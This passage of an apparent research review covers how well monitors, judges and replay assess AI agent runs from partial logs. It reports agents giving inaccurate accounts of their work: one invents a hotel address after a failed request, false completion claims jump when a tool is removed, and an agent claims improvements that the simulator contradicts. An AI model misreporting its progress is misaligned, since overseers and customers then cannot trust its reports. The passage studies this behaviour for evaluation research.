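pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks.

With two tasks, w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. For 500 tasks with ten attempts each, it is about 0.0007. Over 99.9% of the pooled score then comes from comparing different tasks, so even perfectly telling good attempts from bad ones on the same task would barely change the score.

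The next table gives results for the 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models in SWE-agent, a harness for coding tasks. "Within task" compares runs by the same model on the same task. The last row is a predictor based on how often the model's other attempts at the task failed, with no input from the run itself.

| Turns of the log available | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
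| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| None, only the task's failure rate | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Other early monitors did no better. EarlyEval, a released system for predicting failure, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on another large set of coding runs before the agent had done anything. That score can only reflect the task. After one step, its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. The researchers also tried to predict the outcome from the internal activations of two models, and the average within-task AUROC was about 0.51. *Doomed from the Start* is based on such probes and reports that they can trigger useful early stops. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspect that early signals of this kind partly reflect how hard the task is.

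These monitors are all statistical models that work from activations or from features such as message length, error words and repetition. None of them reads a log and reasons about it, as a judge would. A good judge might find signs of trouble that they miss, but that needs to be tested within individual tasks before anyone assumes it.

The results are even worse for more capable agents. Across 17 models on one set of tasks, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. For the Qwen model in the set of runs where EarlyEval did poorly, AUROC stayed near 0.5 from the second turn to the twentieth. Perhaps weak agents fail in ways that show early, such as endless loops, while strong agents fail over details that come up late. The researchers don't claim that capability causes the drop in AUROC, since the models also differ in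 other ways.

The early monitors' within-task AUROCs, between 0.50 and 0.55, are too low to justify stopping runs. In a simulation built from recorded runs of 250 tasks, stopping increased the number of tasks solved only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Adding one of the early monitors to a policy that already chose tasks by difficulty reduced the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2 on average, a difference within the range of chance. Waiting may help. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, and its developers trained it partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task.

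Task difficulty is less of a problem for someone scoring steps than for a monitor. An absolute score of 0.3 after step 4 may mean only that the task is hard. If progress is the change in success probability from one prefix to the next, a judge's fixed opinion of the task cancels out.

### What the fall on HINTBench measures

HINTBench can be used to compare how language models judge whole runs and prefixes. The judge must decide whether the agent did anything unsafe. The logs average 24 steps and come from tasks such as booking travel and banking, and nobody attacks the agent. In one log, a request for a hotel's address times out, but the agent tells the customer that it has found all the addresses and supplies one for that hotel. HINTBench's unsafe logs were made by inserting one to three such errors into safe ones.

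The best score is 80.34 on whole runs and 64.43 on prefixes. The score is the average of two F1 values, one for unsafe runs and one for safe runs. Each F1 value combines the share of runs of that kind that the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it labels a run as that kind.

These two figures are not directly comparable, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the first and GPT-5.5 the second. The mix of logs also differs. There are 400 unsafe and 136 safe whole runs, but 400 prefixes of each kind, so some safe runs must have supplied several prefixes. The table lists each judge separately, and its last column subtracts false alarms from correct detections.

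| Judge | Reads | Average F1 | Unsafe logs caught | Safe logs wrongly flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole run | 80.34 | 87.5% | 24.3% | 63 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prefix | 64.35 | 40.3% | 6.5% | 34 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole run | 72.37 | 85.5% | 40.4% | 45 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Prefix | 64.43 | 45.0% | 13.0% | 32 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Whole run | 80.14 | 83.0% | 15.4% | 68 points |
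| Kimi-K2.5 | Prefix | 63.92 | 39.8% | 6.8% | 33 points |

The mix of safe and unsafe logs doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers drew equal numbers of whole runs, Sonnet scored 82.13 and GPT-5.5 72.66, both slightly higher than before. The judges did become more reluctant to call anything unsafe, which lowers both detections and false alarms. But the gap between detections and false alarms also shrank for all three judges, so they had more trouble telling unsafe logs from safe ones.

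Part of this difference comes from the number of errors rather than from hindsight. Each unsafe prefix contains one error, at its end, whereas the unsafe runs contain 2.3 errors on average, and detecting one is enough to flag a run. If Sonnet noticed each error independently with a probability of 0.40, it would catch 64% of the runs with two errors and 78% of those with three. It caught 87.5% of the whole unsafe runs. Extra errors could therefore account for much of the difference, and later observations, such as a message confirming that private notes went to the wrong person, may account for the rest. The later errors may also have been easier to spot.

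An unsafe prefix already contains the risky action, so the judge doesn't have to predict anything. In the hotel example, the prefix includes both the failed request and the invented address. A judge that misses errors like this one more than half the time is failing to read the prefix, whatever the best possible score may be.

### Mistakes that remain when the future is hidden

Agents that report on their own work are also judging a prefix, since they can't see what comes next. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested such reports in simulated customer service for a telephone company. Each message to the customer had to end with a tag for the current stage: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or finished. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh environment and read the environment's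 state. They did this before looking at the agent's tag, and nothing later in the run affected the answer. Until the state first changed, they accepted either "still gathering information" or "ready to act" as correct.

The table gives the percentage of correct tags. For the last two models, the researchers first removed a formatting wrapper that their standard check rejected.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
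|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4 | 5.8–11.5 | 87.3–88.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were almost always wrong once work was under way. For the five models whose reports were least accurate at this stage, between 82% and 90% of the readable errors were reports of a stage the agent had already left, and the rest were premature claims of completion. The agents could still do the work. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed the task even though it had reported in both of its mid-task tags that it had not yet changed anything.

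Astra's errors are different and easier to defend. Like Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it often reported finished tasks as unfinished. Leaving aside cases that the agent had to hand over to a human, these models nearly always named an earlier stage when a task was finished but the customer had not yet said anything to suggest that the problem was solved. An agent that has changed a setting but not yet heard whether the phone works has some reason to wait before calling the task finished. The researchers could tell from the environment's state that it was finished, but the agent may not have had enough evidence to say so.

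Circumstances that don't affect the task can also change what an agent reports. In a second set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and told it that another system would handle the unfinished step. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The agents may have meant that they had nothing left to do, not that the task was finished.

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), evaluators had the harder task of judging a change's effect before anyone had measured it. An agent edited a website to increase sign-ups, making one change per cycle, and a simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated how many visitors would sign up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but simulated sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

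A stronger model then judged each change before it went live. It read all the files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject changes without good evidence. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. In one cycle it approved a new opening section with a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23 because the simulator penalised heavier pages. The study is a small pilot that ran each arrangement three times and used one hand-written formula to simulate real visitors' behaviour.

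The same judge made no such errors on a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements, such as having a form with an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. It could check all five in the files, and it went wrong only on the task where the files lacked the evidence it needed. The agent overrated its work on the second task too, even though it had the same evidence as the judge. Its reports remained useless, and a loop that relied on them accepted unproductive changes in half of its cycles.

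Some of the judge's "errors" on the first task may have been good judgements of decision quality. Shortening a form or adding a clear benefit is usually sensible, even if it fails on this site. The judge also rejected removing an email check because it predicted more unverified sign-ups. The simulator counted that change as an improvement, but the owner of a real website might agree with the judge.

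Repetition is one sign of lost progress that requires no forecast. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, compare the agent's thought and action at each turn with all its earlier turns:

stagnation at turn i = the highest similarity between turn i and any earlier turn j.

One version of the score measures shared wording, another measures similar meaning, and a third uses a model's judgment. On the small agents the researchers trained, the three agreed closely, with correlations above 0.92. Because the score uses nothing after the judged step, the ending can't bias it. In the test repair, it would probably flag the reruns at steps 7 and 8, but it might also mark down step 11, where the agent runs the same test again and finds that it passes. Cao and colleagues allow for harmless repetition by comparing each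 agent with a stronger one on the same tasks, rather than relying on the raw score.

### Why judgements from a prefix are less accurate

A judge may score lower on prefixes because it reads them badly, or because the outcome was still open and access to the ending had made the judge look more perceptive than it was.

Even a judge that estimates success probability perfectly must have a low AUROC at some points. In the earlier example, 100 runs all have a success probability of 0.5 after step 8, which becomes 0.8 for half of them and 0.2 for the other half after step 9. After step 8 the judge correctly gives every run the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. After step 9, 80% of the runs that will fail have the low score and 80% of those that will succeed have the high one. In a pair of one failure and one success, the judge then ranks them correctly with probability 0.64 and ties them with probability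 0.32, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. It reaches 1 only at the end of the run. The AUROC rises because the outcomes become more certain, while the judge's skill stays the same.

On this view, a judge that sees only a prefix shouldn't be measured against scores on whole runs, at least when the question is about the outcome. The weak early results within a task would partly reflect real uncertainty, which also fits the finding that strong agents' failures are harder to predict. Park and Choi's results with a strong judge support this reading, since its errors disappeared once the files contained everything it needed.

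Other evidence points to poor reading of the steps already taken. The correct stage of a customer-service task depends on what has already happened, but GPT-5.5 named it wrongly in about nine out of ten mid-task reports. The judges in *HINTBench* overlooked errors that the prefix contained. In Liu and colleagues' study, JEV gave a low score to opening the microwave when the task asked for a heated mug and the mug was cold. Uncertainty about the future does not explain these errors. If seeing later steps improves the judge's verdict in such cases, those steps compensate for a weakness that a better judge would not have.

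Which explanation is right depends largely on what the judge is asked to rate. For decision quality, the prefix contains nearly everything relevant, so a judge who rates steps well only after seeing the rest of the log is either reading the prefix badly or using evidence that it should ignore. For success probability, much of the lost accuracy depended on information that no one had at the time, so a judge that answers "about even" may be correct.

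Two tests would help show how many of the judge's errors in a particular study are due to evidence absent from the prefix and how many to evidence the judge missed. One is to give careful people the same prefixes. On HINTBench, trained human evaluators averaged 91.04 on whole runs, but there is no human score for the prefixes to compare with the models' 64. The other is to show the judge the same prefix again with a pointer to a passage already in it, such as the failed address request. If the verdict improves, the evidence was there and the judge had missed it. The pointer comes from hindsight, so this test can diagnose a judge but should not be used to produce the ratings.

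Neither test gives the true chance of success from a prefix. A single recorded run doesn't either, because it shows only one of many possible endings. A judge who estimated a 0.6 chance of success may have been right even if the run failed.

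## Re-running the agent from an earlier step

Executed replay shows how else a recorded run could have ended. Researchers restore the environment to an earlier step, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it succeeds. This estimates the probability of success from that step without relying on a judge's opinion, so a judge's knowledge of how the recorded run ended can't bias the estimate.

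### How executed replay works

To measure step 4 of the test repair, a researcher would do the following.

1. Start a fresh copy of the repository and repeat the recorded actions from steps 1 to 3, checking that each one returns the output in the log.
2. Carry out the original action at step 4, the edit to the parser.
3. Give the agent the recorded history up to this point and nothing more, then let it continue with new random choices until it submits a repair or uses up its remaining steps.
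4. Run the full test suite and record a success or a failure.
5. Repeat all of this many times, then do the same with a different action at step 4, such as opening the settings file.
6. Compare the success rates.

The continuations differ because a language model chooses its actions partly at random. Everything else has to stay the same, including the model, the harness and the budget. An agent that started with 20 steps has 16 left after step 4, so giving it 20 more would overstate its chances of success.

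Restoring the environment is often the hard part. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) replayed coding agents' runs on SWE-bench Verified. After re-running each command, they compared its output and the changed files with the original record and dropped the run at the first mismatch. They could restore 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that change between executions.

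### Why the original action has to be re-run

Re-running only the alternatives and using the recorded result for the original action takes less compute, but it can bias the comparison. The recorded result is a single draw, and researchers often select a run because it failed. Suppose the parser edit leads to success 60% of the time. In the failed version of the test repair, the edit would score 0% with this method. An alternative that succeeds 40% of the time would then look 40 percentage points better than the edit, when it is 20 points worse.

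Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how much this matters. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action:

repair score = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

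When the researchers picked steps at random and re-ran the original actions, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations, even though every recorded run had failed. Without the second term, a replacement action that made no difference could still score almost 28 points.

In one case, an automatic check rejected an agent's email to a customer about late deliveries. Seven models each proposed a better email at step 43, and all five continuations from each new email succeeded, compared with one in five after the original. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and none of the continuations succeeded, compared with three in five after the original refund. If the baseline had been the recorded failure instead of continuations from the original refund, this harmful change would have scored 0 instead of −60.

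Chance recovery is much rarer in other systems. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) examined 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks. Restarting the tasks without guidance repaired 6.9% of the failures, and methods that gave the agents feedback did no better. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline for each agent and task they study.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, compares the original action with four others that the same agent proposed from the same prefix. If p(a) is the success rate when the agent takes action a and then continues,

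contrast = p(original) − ¼ × [p(a₁) + p(a₂) + p(a₃) + p(a₄)].

Suppose the parser edit succeeds 60% of the time. The alternatives are opening the settings file (80%), rereading the parser (50%), rerunning the test (45%) and editing the data file (25%). Their average is 50%, so the contrast is +10 points, even though opening the settings file was 20 points better than the edit. If the agent had proposed an alternative with a 40% success rate instead of opening the settings file, the contrast would have been +20 points. The result therefore depends on which alternatives the agent proposed.

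The contrast resembles progress, which is the change in success probability from one prefix to the next. But Zhang weights the four alternatives equally instead of weighting each possible action by how likely the agent is to take it, as progress does.

### How many continuations are enough

If the true success rate is p, the rate measured over n continuations has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of

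√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 16 continuations and a true rate of 0.5, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.125. The difference between two actions measured this way has a standard error of √(0.125² + 0.125²) ≈ 0.18, so a measured gap of 20 points could easily be chance.

Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 requires

2 × 0.25 / n = 0.05², so n = 200 continuations per action.

Even then, a 95% interval extends about 10 points on either side of the estimate. Zhang's contrast is slightly more precise for the same number of continuations per action, because its baseline averages four actions. With 16 continuations per action, its standard error is about 0.14 at a rate of 0.5. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 125 continuations of each of the five actions, or 625 for one step.

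Very small samples can also make an effect appear where there is none. In an earlier stage of the study, Zhang ran each action only three times, and 540 of 1,768 steps had a non-zero contrast. For most of those 540 steps, a contrast of zero was impossible. If exactly one of the 15 continuations at a step succeeds, the original action's success rate is either 1/3 or 0 and the alternatives' average is either 0 or 1/12, so the two can't be equal. Zhang calculated that about 537 steps would have had a non-zero contrast even if the successes had fallen on the five actions at random.

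A measured difference of zero can be just as misleading. At 1,184 of those steps, all 15 continuations failed. But an action that succeeds 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row, so the data ruled out only very large differences.

### Two measurements of the same steps

Zhang's main experiment tests whether replay gives the same result twice. It uses 43 runs by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the ALFWorld household environment. Zhang chose four steps from each run and continued the run from each step 16 times with the original action and 16 times with each of four alternatives. Zhang then repeated the measurement with new random choices, for a total of 27,520 continuations (43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2) over 172 steps. The steps and actions were identical both times, so without sampling error the two sets of contrasts would match exactly.

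The table compares parts of the first measurement with the whole of the second. Pearson correlation measures how closely the sizes of the contrasts agree, while Spearman correlation measures only how closely their order agrees. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Continuations per action, first measurement | Pearson | Spearman | Average difference in the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
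| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 13.6 points |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 9.2 points |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 7.1 points |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 5.6 points |

With more continuations, the two measurements agreed much better on the sizes of the contrasts but hardly better on their order. This is probably because most steps made little difference and a few made a large one. Both measurements can detect the few large contrasts, which dominate the Pearson correlation, while ranking the many small ones almost at random. Only 3 of the 172 contrasts had an interval that excluded zero.

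The order was more stable within runs. Four steps make six pairs, so the 43 runs contain 258 pairs. In 108 of them, the two steps tied in at least one measurement. The measurements agreed on the order of 103 of the other 150 pairs, or 69%. The median Spearman correlation within a run was 0.600, but Zhang could calculate it for only 29 runs, because in the other 14 all four contrasts were equal in at least one measurement. A developer can therefore put some trust in a large contrast, but not much in whether a step ranks fifth or fifteenth.

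Zhang had Qwen2.5-72B score each step −1, 0 or 1, and compared the scores with contrasts from the earlier stage, which used three continuations per action. The median correlation within a run was 0.114 across 32 runs. That is small, but shuffled scores rarely did as well (p = 0.0024 after adjustment). Even a perfect judge would correlate imperfectly with such noisy contrasts, so the figure may understate the judge's skill. Zhang could compare the judge with both the three-continuation and the 16-continuation contrasts on only 13 of the 43 runs. The median correlation on those runs was 0.775 for both sets of contrasts, with an interval from 0 to 0.775 for the 16-continuation set, so the comparison doesn't show that more continuations improve the agreement.

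### Choosing where to intervene

A developer may not need a full ranking of steps if a score can find a good one from which to retry a failed run. Zhang tested this on 30 failed runs, using four rules to choose among the four measured steps. The first rule chose the action in which the agent's model had the least confidence, and the second chose the step with the judge's lowest score. The third used a hindsight score, based on the probability the agent's model assigned to the action when given the run's outcome. The fourth chose a step at random.

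At the chosen step, Zhang used the first measurement to select the most successful of the four alternatives and the second to evaluate it. Using the same continuations for both would exaggerate the benefit. If four alternatives each have a true success rate of 10% and are continued 16 times each, the highest observed success rate will average about 18% by chance.

| Step chosen by | Selected alternative succeeds | Original action succeeds when re-run | Gain over original action | Gain over the random choice of step |
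|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.1 points | – |
| Agent's lowest confidence | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Lowest hindsight score | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Judge's lowest score | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |

The gain of 8.5 points has an interval from 0.6 to 20.6, so changing the action at these steps probably helped. But other steps might also have had useful alternatives, so the gain doesn't establish that the scores identified good steps. The last column tests the choice of step, where the intervals for confidence and the hindsight score run from −2.1 to 13.3 points. The two rows also aren't independent evidence, because both methods chose the same step in 23 of the 30 runs.

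Zhang's later breakdown of the 8.5 points shows why the first comparison looks so favourable. Averaged over all four steps, the selected alternative beat the original action by 3.75 points. Another 2.4 points came from the original action doing unusually badly at the chosen steps, where it succeeded 1.7% of the time compared with an average of 4.1%. Only the remaining 2.3 points came from the selected alternative succeeding more often at the chosen steps than at an average one.

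### What hindsight information added

Zhang also tested the hindsight information directly by removing the outcome and the final observation from the prompt that produced the hindsight score. The method then chose a different step in 7 of the 30 runs, but the average success rate didn't change. The interval for the difference is narrow, from −0.6 to 0.6 points, mainly because the two versions chose the same step in the other 23 runs and so shared continuations.

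A second test let the method choose from nearly all the steps in each run and used new continuations. The choice of step now changed in 13 runs. Success was 6.5% with the hindsight information and 7.3% without it, and the interval for the difference was −5.0 to 3.1 points. Both versions still compared each step's score with the average over the whole run, so neither could have worked while the run was in progress.

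The third test was a short training pilot. Zhang continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter ALFWorld agent, once with step scores that used later information and once with scores that did not. Both agents started with 77 successes on 128 tasks. After three updates they had 72 and 70, and after six they had 70 and 72. Hindsight had little chance to affect these results, because training compared groups of eight attempts at the same task, and in the hindsight version only 7 of 96 groups contained both successes and failures. Only 9% of steps received any of the additional credit.

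Zhang calls these results unresolved, which is different from finding no effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a useful one. After six updates, the training interval ran from −10.2 to 7.0 points, which includes the 4.6-point improvement that Liu and colleagues found in ALFWorld when their judge saw the whole run. A claim of no meaningful effect would require an interval containing only differences too small to matter.

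The recovery test had the same problem. In Zhang's simulation, if the confidence method had a true advantage of 5 points over the random choice, the interval would be above zero only 46% of the time with 30 failures and 92% of the time with 80.

Canale and Soulis compared diagnosis with and without knowledge of the ending more broadly. Four models corrected the same 62 failed runs in two roles. In the after-the-event role, a model saw the whole run and knew that it had failed. In the live role, it saw the run only up to each irreversible action, such as a refund, and could replace one such action without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points after the event and 30.6 points live. The other three models showed no detectable difference between the roles.

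Knowing the ending may have helped Sol, but in the live role it also had to choose when to act. Its live corrections tended to come early, and 81% of them made the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

### Testing replay on planted causes

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests replay on small artificial processes with known causes, because real logs don't include the true causes needed to check its results. The basic operation is to redraw an action, so the agent chooses again from the same prefix and then continues. Shah compares the resulting failure rate with the recorded outcome.

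This comparison can mislead, because redrawing one action also redraws every later one. Suppose a run has three steps, only step 2 matters, and the agent gets it wrong half the time. Redrawing step 2 of a failed run makes it succeed half the time, and redrawing step 3 never does. But redrawing step 1 also makes the run succeed half the time, even though step 1 is irrelevant, because the agent then gets another chance at step 2.

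Shah's rule is to name the latest step at which redrawing still has a measurable effect, which is step 2 here. The method found the right step in a three-step test with a cause planted in the middle. Another method is to subtract neighbouring success rates. The agent succeeds 50% of the time when re-run from before step 1, 50% from before step 2 and 0% from before step 3, so the whole loss occurred at step 2.

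In a real run, the rule can select a step where the agent missed a chance to recover instead of the step where it made the original error. In the failed test repair, the agent made the harmful change at step 10, but the rule selects step 12 if the agent sometimes runs the full test suite when it redraws that step. With too few continuations, the rule could also miss a small effect at a late step and select an earlier one.

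Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong, and Shah planted such a case. The exact total effect, measured as the drop in the failure rate, is 0.91, which corresponds to each step going wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers the failure rate to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

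The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It averages what fixing a step at its recorded mistake adds to the failure rate, with the other step redrawn and with it fixed:

½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455 for each step.

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. These tests check that the calculation recovers known effects, but they can't show that a real environment restores correctly or that a realistic number of continuations is enough. Zhang's repeated measurements address whether there are enough continuations, but without known effects to compare against, they can't reveal an error that both measurements share.

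### Where replay is practical

Replay needs an environment that researchers can reset. They can reset a code repository or a simulated shop, but they can't unsend an email to a real customer, and a live website may have changed by the next attempt. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Hosted models can also give different answers to the same input, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

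The compute required limits most studies to small models. Zhang's 27,520 continuations, run with a 7-billion-parameter model in a text-only environment, generated 82 million tokens and took about 28 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor. Canale and Soulis estimate that continuations with a frontier model would need 10 to 100 times as much compute as with their small agents. Measuring success probability before each of the twelve steps of the test repair would take 2,400 continuations, at 200 per step.

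Shen and colleagues reduced the number of continuations by first making a rough estimate of the success rate at every fifth step, using eight continuations each, and then running more where the rate seemed to fall. They used an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

Replay is also informative only when the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Shen and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 150 coding tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes, and the researchers took failed runs from this group. Stronger agents produce fewer suitable failures. Canale and Soulis found three failures that seemed systematic in 210 attempts by their strongest agent, but when they re-ran the agent, it succeeded at least 60% of the time in all three cases.

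Success probability depends on the agent and its budget, so replaying another company's log with a different model would estimate that model's chance of success, not the chance of the agent that produced the log.

### Success probability and decision quality

Shen and colleagues compared replay with the judgement of four models, which read complete logs and marked the first mistake. The researchers measured the agent's success rate before and after 95 of the marked steps, with at least 16 continuations on each side. At 64 steps (67%), the measured rate did not fall. With so few continuations, a true drop from about 50% to 40% would be missed roughly a third of the time, so the result for any single step is weak evidence. But if most of the marked steps had caused drops of that size, chance alone would not explain why two thirds showed no fall.

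This means the judges' marks are a poor guide to where to restart an agent. In calculations from the recorded runs, restarting at the point that replay identified raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's mark lowered it slightly. The judges may still have been right to call the marked steps mistakes. Submitting without running the full test suite is careless, but if an agent nearly always does it, its success probability already includes that habit and hardly falls when it does so again.

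Replay can also make a reasonable decision look bad. In the run that ended when a usually reliable server failed, the agent's success probability drops at the request, even though sending it was sensible. Re-running the request shows that it usually works, which helps a judge estimate how risky it was, but the judge still has to decide whether the agent should have taken that risk.

Hindsight can also influence which alternative action someone tests. A person who has read the whole log of the test repair might replace the edit at step 4 with opening the settings file. The success rate would probably rise, which would show that a better action was available. But that person already knew about the separator, so the result would not show that the agent had any reason at step 4 to prefer opening that file.
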